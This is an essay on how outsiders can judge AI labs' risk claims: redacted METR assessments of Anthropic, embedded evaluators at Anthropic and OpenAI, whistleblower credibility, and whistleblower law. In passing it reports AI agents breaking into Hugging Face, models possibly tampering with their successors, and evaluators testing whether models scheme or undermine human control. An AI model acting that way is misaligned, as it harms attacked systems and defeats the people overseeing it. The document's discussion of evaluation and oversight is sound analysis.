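*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version was consistent with the central estimate but left out this uncertainty. METR calculated from the private figures that one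 of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR published the review 16 weeks later, on 5 November, when Anthropic already had newer models.

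The evaluator can miss things too. METR worked from records, benchmark scores and interviews between August and October, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor got direct access to the unreleased models. Its knowledge of them depended on what Anthropic had measured and what Anthropic's staff remembered.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day as the review. Anthropic had also redacted from it most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk and to describe where redactions mattered, but readers had to rely on its judgement for much of the reasoning, which METR called less than ideal.

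The headline conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but METR attached several conditions to it. Most of the assessment team agreed with the conclusion, but not all. It applied to well-specified tasks and compared October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate from the main benchmark index was 1.9, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on one assumption about task difficulty. A journalist with room for only one line will report "twice as fast" and leave out these conditions.

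Readers can also confuse numbers that measure different things. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The estimate also doesn't measure how much faster research moves overall, since a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still wait days for a training run. Someone who heard "12 times" from a cousin at the company, then heard on the news that research was moving twice as fast, might conclude that one source was lying.

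### Evaluators inside the labs

Evaluators who work on a lab's premises can recover some of the information that outsiders would otherwise miss. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI. The two companies have since carried out these commitments in different ways.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun work. The company explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six have company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*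 (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. OpenAI can redact confidential information from the organisations' reports and ask them to delay publication.

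| Evaluator and lab | Work | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff, for four months, study whether models try to undermine human control | Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
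| METR at OpenAI | A search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, with a test of its monitoring planned | The assessment covers only that run at first |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, from early December | Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals, to help monitor and correct training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

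In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each staff member Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant further requests.

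The rule about unreleased models is the most serious limit, because outsiders know least about those models. Transluce will have access to at least one of them, and its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will read only about models already on sale.

The rule about conversations protects OpenAI from having a careless remark reported as fact, but it also gives the company some control over what its staff can reveal. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Employees may be cautious anyway because OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October. One of them links the dismissal to communication with METR.

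METR, Apollo and Transluce, the three organisations whose terms are public in some detail, can all tell readers when a restriction affects their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". It can't replace the missing evidence, but it stops a lab from cutting a report without readers knowing.

### What closeness buys and costs

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to work inside AI companies. They used to test a model in its final form, shortly before release. That could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Labs also use their models internally long before release, when a model might tamper with its successor. Some risks also depend on company practices that nobody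 can test from outside, such as whether a company monitors every use of a model and how it responds to alarms.

METR's record supports this. It needed non-public figures to discover that "not yet by a factor of 2" meant 1.97 on one measure. This access didn't stop it from publicly criticising Anthropic's evidence in May or disagreeing about the early warning threshold in November.

But evaluators who need a lab's cooperation have a reason to avoid offending it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is unusually open about this. It explains that any company could have left the exercise before approving the use of its information, and nobody would have been told. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR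 sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by the report's conclusions, but a member of the public choosing between labs would have wanted those comparisons.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes a disclosure by METR, an AI evaluator, that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside from an audit. In terms of the earlier formula, METR's errors may be correlated with Anthropic's, so its agreement with the company is weaker evidence than a stranger's would be, while its disagreement is stronger evidence because friendship would push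 it towards agreeing.

Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Six evaluators among about 5,300 employees is roughly one for every 880. METR cannot stop a release, unlike the citizens' board Slovic imagined, which could have closed the nuclear plant.

Funding raises a similar problem. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a large consulting firm that is also the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic is paying for the evaluations directly, though it admits that pooled or government money would be better. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years.

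An evaluator can depend on a lab for more than money. Accenture could afford to lose its contract with Anthropic, since $200 million a year would be about 0.3 percent of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. But it has tied much of its own business to Anthropic's products, and would gain nothing from finding them dangerous. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce and covers only its computing costs, equipment and workspace, but Transluce still needs OpenAI's goodwill to get the broader access the two have discussed for 2027.

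Looking independent probably matters as much to the public's trust in an evaluator as being independent. People gave much more trust to Covid advisers who refused to adjust findings to suit politicians, but few will read an evaluator's terms closely enough to tell whether it has shown similar independence. They will notice who pays the evaluator and who is friends with whom. Pooled funding would fix the payment problem without reducing evaluators' access. The friendships are harder to address, because people who understand a frontier model well enough to inspect it have mostly worked, studied or lived alongside the people who built it.

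In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists have to trust their honesty but not their judgement. Readers could then tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks METR came fairly close to this in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. She thinks its November assessment of Anthropic fell well short because most of the best evidence was missing.

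### Claims a computer can check

Outsiders can check some claims with almost no trust in whoever makes them. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read, but it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

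Most of Goldman's tests gave a sceptic reasons for caution. The mathematician and the AI both came from a company that was about to sell shares to the public and had much to gain from the publicity. But someone who thought Anthropic's executives were liars could still run the checker on their own computer and get the same answer.

A little trust is still needed, because the checker must be sound and the theorem typed into it must really be the Riemann hypothesis. But many people have studied the small program at the checker's core, and the theorem's statement is short enough for any competent mathematician to read. Most of the public still depends on those mathematicians, but now thousands of people anywhere in the world can do the checking without the company's permission, and any of them could make a name by finding a mistake. Their errors should be much less closely tied to Anthropic's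 than those of six people working in its office.

Safety claims can't yet be written precisely enough for a computer to prove them. "Every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes" has an exact meaning, but nobody knows how to give one to "this model will not deceive its users." Cotra similarly complains that labs' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Checking a proof that a model wrote also doesn't show whether the model is safe.

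Outsiders can partly check some claims. Anyone can rerun a published test on a released model, so a lab that exaggerated its result would risk embarrassment, though it may have trained the model to do well on that test. A lab could also publish a digital fingerprint of each confidential report when the report is finished. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but if the report ever came out, anyone could confirm that the lab had not rewritten it, though not that it was true. A fingerprint of the private version of Anthropic's August report would have let outsiders check that version for changes if it is ever released.

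### Risks that companies leave out

These checks all start from a claim, but most large companies make very few claims about AI risk. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They searched 539 annual reports, policies and other public documents for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to dangerous capabilities. A language model sorted the passages and people checked its classifications.

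Thirty-two percent of the top 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimated that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of error of eight points, which implies about 65 percent of those ranked 101 to 1,000. To count as acknowledging a risk, a company only had to recognise that it existed, without having to describe what it was doing about it.

Companies that did acknowledge risks mostly chose familiar ones. Discrimination, cyberattacks and weapons, fraud, loss of privacy and the devaluing of human creativity made up over half of all acknowledgements. Almost no company mentioned a race to deploy AI at the expense of safety, or the concentration of power in whoever controls it, although a panel of 272 experts had rated both among the most severe risks. Most of September's warnings were about misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their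 makers didn't intend, but only 15 percent of companies that develop general-purpose AI acknowledged it, while 85 percent acknowledged discrimination.

The study left out companies without publicly traded shares, including several developers of the most capable models. The 15 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, which discuss misalignment at length, and better evidence about the listed technology companies that compete with them. A company that doesn't mention a risk may still be managing it, and mentioning a risk doesn't prove that a company manages it. The researchers emailed 178 companies to ask for corrections or missing documents, and 16 replied.

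Even this study had a financial tie to its subject. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for it and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, had no influence on the results. Unlike the evaluators inside the labs, the researchers used only public documents and published their data and code, so a reader who suspects the bank swayed the results can redo the analysis.

Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard list of risks, as many already do for climate change. When Britain made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Emissions are easier to report than AI risk, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in every company, and an auditor can estimate emissions from fuel bills. A standard form would at least make omissions visible,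 so an employee who knew that a lab had left something out could show where it was missing.

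## When whistleblowers and departing staff are believed

A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses wrongdoing or danger within it. Someone who works at an AI lab can tell the public what its reports leave out, but few listeners have any tie to that person and most cannot see the evidence. Listeners therefore decide whether to believe the whistleblower based on the person's job, motives and sacrifices, and on what colleagues say.

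### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, in Coxon's view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing to build vastly more powerful AI first because they expected every rival to be less responsible.

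Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Eighty-three minutes later, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment-science lead, replied that this was correct. He added that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence aligned with human goals. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

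Coxon's posts had 142 million views within about 36 hours, according to Axios, though fewer people saw them because X counts repeat viewings. By then, members of Congress from both parties had responded. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually argues for beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and wanted guardrails. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency".

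On 13 September Dario Amodei told CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, notes that the two agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei's essay the day before ruled out halting training. In early October Coxon was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward.

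### Why this warning spread

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's message with similar earlier warnings from better-known people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million views.

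One possible explanation is that Coxon's warning cost him money. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested (became his to keep). But Mills published this on the evening of 9 September, when Coxon's first post already had more than 115 million views, which was too late to explain most of the post's reach. Daniel Kokotajlo's bigger sacrifice in 2024 had attracted much less attention. He left OpenAI that spring and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

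Confirmation from insiders is a better explanation. Hubinger's reply had 37.2 million views within two days, more than the 24.1 million for the post it endorsed. Colleagues had mostly stayed silent about previous resignations. Someone who had dismissed Coxon as a junior employee with a grievance now had to explain why his former employer's safety staff agreed with him.

The timing also helped, because listeners who doubted that AI could escape human control now had examples. OpenAI had revealed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) describes a similar disclosure by Anthropic about its own models, made around a week apart from OpenAI's.

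But confirmation and timing cannot be the whole explanation, because both were present in late July. After the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers, signed a letter asking for tools to slow AI development deliberately. They far outnumbered the handful who backed Coxon, but Lichtenberg found that the political response to the letter was much weaker.

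A single person who quits a job makes a simpler story than a petition, and Coxon's announcement was well prepared. *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, as paddo notes. The public was also becoming angrier about AI. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64 percent opposed building data centres rapidly and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, likewise argues that the same message was reaching a changed audience.

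Luck may have mattered too. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, which leads more people to repeat it. Cascades can spread false claims as well as true ones, so Coxon's huge audience doesn't make him more credible than Hinton or Sharma.

Coxon's resignation alone cannot separate these explanations, because it differed from earlier resignations in the sacrifice, the confirmation, the timing, the public mood and the press coverage all at once. View counts also don't measure belief. Polls later that month found widespread worry about AI, but none had asked the same people the same questions just before he resigned.

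### What a costly warning is worth

Whatever made people notice Coxon, his sacrifice gave them a reason to believe that he was sincere. How much should such a warning change a listener's mind? Let p be the listener's estimate of the chance that the danger is real, a the chance that an employee would warn if it were, and b the chance that the employee would warn if it weren't. After a warning, the estimate should be:

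p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the danger is real. Resigning in protest is a large sacrifice, so few people do it, even if they are worried. If a sincere employee has a 0.08 chance of resigning in protest when the danger is real and a 0.02 chance when it isn't, then a resignation should raise the listener's estimate to (0.3 × 0.08) / (0.3 × 0.08 + 0.7 × 0.02), or 63 percent.

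If employees lost nothing by giving a warning, far more of them would give one. Each might do so with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it weren't, because even mild worry would be enough. The same listener's belief in the danger would then rise only to 46 percent. A warning is stronger evidence when the employee stands to lose something by giving it, because the potential loss deters people who are only slightly worried, and there are more of them when there is little to worry about.

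This reasoning assumes that the employee is sincere. Some employees may want attention, a book contract or a political career, and would have a 5% chance of warning whether or not the danger was real. The table shows how the estimate changes with the share of such employees.

| Share of employees who would warn for publicity | Estimate after a warning, starting from 30% |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
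| A quarter | 53% |
| Half | 44% |
| Three-quarters | 37% |
| All | 30% |

If half of employees are publicity seekers, the listener should also become more suspicious of anyone who speaks up. Publicity seekers warn 5 percent of the time and sincere employees 3.8 percent on average, so a warning raises the chance that the speaker wants publicity from 50 to 57 percent.

Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, which would rise in value if talk of doom attracted investors to AI and fall if it led to strict regulation. He also became famous. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, but nobody has published the number of shares he gave up.

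A bigger problem with applying the calculation to news stories is that it only works for an employee the listener had in mind beforehand. The labs have thousands of staff, and the public hears mainly about those who warn. If 1,000 employees each had a 0.02 chance of warning when there was no danger, about 20 would still warn, and a journalist could profile any of them. A report that an AI researcher has resigned in protest is therefore weak evidence on its own. The listener needs to know how many employees warned out of all those who could have. If the employees decided independently, 80 warnings would be alarming, but 30 would be reassuring because that is much closer to the 20 expected without any danger.

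This gives people who know an insider an advantage. A woman whose cousin works at a lab will notice whether he stays calm or panics, so she can use the calculation as it stands. Everyone else has to estimate a rate from scattered headlines. The July letter gives a rough one, since its 1,300 signers are about 6 percent of the 20,900 research and engineering staff at the leading AI companies. But signing a letter with many colleagues takes little sacrifice, and this one asked for the means to slow down, which a person might want as a precaution.

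Making a sacrifice to speak out also shows only that the speaker believes the claim. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI companies, makes this point about Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He thinks Coxon, after about three years among staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, could testify to what they commonly believe. But he argues that neither Coxon nor the others at those companies necessarily know how a machine could wipe out humanity, because that depends on war, politics and much else outside their training. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but was afraid that competition would force it to.

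Hubinger's reply is therefore excellent evidence for Coxon's narrow claim that AI researchers fear AI, since the best way to find out is to ask them. It also makes it much harder to argue that the labs don't believe their own warnings. It is far weaker evidence that those fears are justified, because Hubinger and Coxon did not reach their judgements independently.

### Research on credibility

Most research on whistleblowers concerns fraud and other misconduct at work. It suggests that people who investigate complaints care a great deal about who makes them. The management researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli argued in 1995 that whistleblowers who give their names are more likely to stop wrongdoing than anonymous ones, partly because others find them more credible. James Hunton and Jacob Rose tested this in 2011 with company directors on audit committees. The directors found anonymous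 allegations less credible and would have spent less on investigating them.

Anonymity protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but it also hides the job, motive and sacrifice that strangers would use to judge their credibility. Coxon's sacrifice made him more credible only because he gave his name. If he had posted anonymously as "a researcher at a leading lab", readers could not have told his post from a prank.

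Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied about two million reports that employees had made through companies' internal hotlines, and found that managers were nearly 50 percent more likely to confirm second-hand reports than first-hand ones. This may be because people pass on a second-hand story only when it is serious or when several colleagues have told it. Investigators can check such a story against the company's records, but the public can't do this with a rumour about an AI lab.

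Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 41 percent of the cases in healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered, compared with 14 percent in other industries. They found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous suits. A selfish motive can therefore bring out true information, provided a court checks it. Nobody pays rewards for exposing AI risk as such, and no court has ruled on whether AI could cause extinction.

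In 82 percent of cases where the employee's name was known, the whistleblower was fired, quit under pressure, or had their job changed for the worse. Retaliation can make a claim more believable, since a company seldom bothers to punish someone whose claims are obviously baseless. It can also make the person look bitter, especially if the dismissal came before the accusation. Coxon avoided this problem by resigning, but he then had no retaliation to point to.

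### Tobacco, reactors and Facebook

Jeffrey Wigand was head of research at Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette company, until it fired him in 1993. He later accused its former chief executive of lying to Congress about nicotine and addiction. Investigators hired by the company compiled a 500-page dossier on his private life, but *The Wall Street Journal* found much of it unsupported. CBS delayed broadcasting an interview with him because its lawyers feared a lawsuit over his confidentiality agreement.

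Wigand's claims held up because the public could check them against Brown & Williamson's own documents. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had secretly copied thousands of pages of them, and an anonymous sender mailed a set to a professor in California in 1994. In one 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer wrote that it was in the business of "selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1998 the tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

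In February 1976 Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned together from General Electric's nuclear division in California, where each had worked for more than a decade. They told Congress that nuclear power was too dangerous to continue. Like Coxon, they mostly warned about accidents that had not yet happened. Bridenbaugh was particularly worried that the containment around one type of reactor could fail under pressure.

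Four months later, Californians voted about two to one against a ballot measure that would have restricted nuclear power. The engineers had more success with politicians. The state legislature had just passed a law that blocked new plants until the country had a way to dispose of their waste, partly to head off the measure. In 2011, reactors of the type that worried Bridenbaugh melted down at Fukushima and their containments leaked. However, the meltdowns happened because a tsunami had cut off the reactors' power, which was not the failure he had feared most.

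Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of its internal research before she left in 2021. She gave them to journalists, Congress and the financial regulator. According to one slide, Instagram, which Facebook owned, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It also pointed out that Haugen had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision meeting with its top executives. This was a fair point about her seniority, but it didn't matter much because anyone could read the slide.

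| | Wigand | General Electric engineers | Haugen | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Head of research | Managing engineers | Product manager | Pretraining researcher |
| Kind of claim | Past deception | Future accidents | Present harm and deception | Future catastrophe |
| Documents | Yes, through someone else | Few | Tens of thousands of pages | None |
| Departure | Fired before speaking | Resigned in protest | Left, then spoke | Resigned in protest |
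| Support from serving staff | Little in public | Little in public | Little in public | Several, by name |

Documents made the biggest difference. They let people who had never met Wigand or Haugen, and had no reason to like them, check their claims. Coxon had no documents, and they might not have helped much, because no memo can prove that a future model will escape human control. Leaked test results could show what current models do, but companies treat the results as trade secrets, and some could help criminals.

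Colleagues still at the company publicly backed Coxon. They could do this because Anthropic's chief executive had already warned about the same danger, so Hubinger, one of those colleagues, was not contradicting his employer. If Wigand's former colleagues had backed him, they would have been accusing their bosses of lying.

### OpenAI's dismissals

Three weeks after Coxon resigned, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of it. Wang had co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

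OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke its rules. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company found a pattern of misconduct in how they handled sensitive information. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. On 9 October it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not publish the details.

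Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and in separate posts. Korbak said a manager told him, without putting it in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The letter says he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by humans. According to the letter, board members and top executives knew of this work, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

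Wang's case concerned an executive's inbox, which she had access to for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information to *The Information*, a technology news site, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model might be harder to monitor.

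Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have enforced its rules sincerely, and the rules may have been so unclear that careful people broke them. An employer may also have legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, so its silence is weak evidence against it. The researchers had their reputations to protect. It would help outsiders decide if they knew what the policies said in the summer and whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff outside safety the same way, but the public has neither piece of information.

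The beliefs of remaining staff may matter more than who was right. According to the letter, if conduct was normal one month and grounds for dismissal the next, employees can only guess where the line is. In the earlier calculation, a harsher penalty lowers the chance of a warning in every case. If that chance fell from 0.08 to 0.01 when the danger was real, and from 0.02 to 0.001 when it wasn't, a warning would raise the listener's estimate that the danger was real to 81 percent. But the public would hardly ever hear a warning, and would learn almost nothing from the silence.

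David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 3 October 2026).

### Contracts and shares

Confidentiality agreements and share grants can discourage staff from speaking out even if no one threatens them. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company. People who refused could lose their vested shares. After the story appeared, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares and released most former staff from their promise not to criticise it. That summer, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting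 to the authorities.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They wanted the companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with boards and regulators, and to tolerate public warnings if that channel failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

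The effect of share grants is less visible. Grants typically vest over several years, so an employee who loses their job for speaking out also loses the unvested shares, which can be worth far more than the salary if the company's value is rising fast. Coxon left before his six-month mark, which made his sacrifice easy to explain to strangers. Someone who has worked at a lab for three years may give up more in future shares but already own millions of dollars' worth, so the sacrifice looks smaller.

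### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the most specific law. It forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk. This is roughly a danger that a model could help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and update them every month on any investigation.

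SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to investigate. Coxon trained models and posted publicly on X, so the law would probably not have helped him if Anthropic had sued. A safety researcher who told METR too much would also have a weak claim, because METR is not a public authority. A broader California law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the government or a manager, but building a dangerous model isn't necessarily illegal.

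From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports that covered employees make, without names. The public lacks a count of warnings that doesn't depend on who attracts journalists' attention, and these summaries could partly provide one.

The European Union protects more people. Since 2 August 2026, its 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, and if a whistleblower suffers harm, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason. Going public is lawful if the authorities have failed to act or if there is an imminent danger to the public. The directive also treats the whistleblower's motives as irrelevant. This makes sense for a court, which can examine the evidence, but a stranger reading a post has little except the motive to judge by. Most insiders work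 in the United States, where the directive would seldom protect their jobs.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, and protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public even if the company had broken no law. Employees could not sign these rights away in agreements like the one OpenAI used. If the present Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

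Anthropic's share listing brought its employees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The act would protect a researcher who reported a belief that the company had misled investors about a model's dangers, but not one who believed the company had described the dangers honestly and was wrong to go ahead.

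### Strangers and neighbours

All these laws protect a whistleblower from an employer, but most offer no protection from neighbours, friends and former colleagues, who can make life just as hard. Wigand lived in Louisville, Kentucky, where Brown & Williamson had its headquarters and tobacco was a major industry. A Kentucky court ordered him not to reveal the company's secrets. He found allies nearly 600 miles away in Mississippi, where people had little to lose if cigarette makers suffered. The state's attorney general was suing the tobacco companies, and Wigand testified there in spite of the order.

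An AI insider in San Francisco is in a position similar to Wigand's in Louisville. Many of the insider's friends work for the labs or own their shares, and a person who falls out with one lab has only a few others to apply to. People far from the industry, such as a nurse in Ohio, have no such stake and can therefore give a whistleblower a fairer hearing than people nearby would.

Strangers can't tell when claims about a whistleblower are false. After Coxon resigned, rumours circulated that he had spent only weeks at Anthropic. Marcus thought they might have come from an inaccurate AI-written profile, and also criticised a thread that portrayed Coxon as a Democratic operative without real evidence. Anyone who had worked with Coxon could have dismissed the rumours about his job at once, but his audience didn't know anyone they could ask.

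Allies help a whistleblower cope with pressure, but they can also make the warning look less independent. The three General Electric engineers were involved with Creative Initiative, a Californian spiritual movement that campaigned against nuclear power. The movement supported them, and the industry used the connection to suggest they had acted out of faith rather than engineering judgement. Coxon's critics made a similar complaint about the three AI-policy accounts that shared his thread within 15 minutes.

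Hubinger and Marks were more useful to Coxon than either kind of ally. They knew the company, had more to lose than a campaigner would, and could confirm his account. As far as anyone knows, they hadn't planned this with him. An insider who is socially distant from the public can therefore be believed if other insiders speak up. No colleague could publicly confirm why OpenAI fired the three researchers, because only the few people who made the decision knew the reasons.

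## Whether AI policy made on insiders' advice is accepted as legitimate

People can believe an insider's warning and still reject a rule based on it. A shop owner in Ohio might accept that a new model is dangerous, yet resent losing the tool her business runs on because a few people in San Francisco advised the government to ban it. Whether she goes along with the ban depends on whether she sees it as legitimate, which depends on how the government made the decision as well as what it decided.

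### Three sources of legitimacy

Political scientists have studied this problem mostly in the European Union, where officials write technical rules for hundreds of millions of people, most of whom could not name one of those officials. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf argued that people might accept such rules because they had a say, for instance through elections, or because the rules work well for them. In 2013 the political scientist Vivien Schmidt added a third reason, that the process is fair, open and competent.

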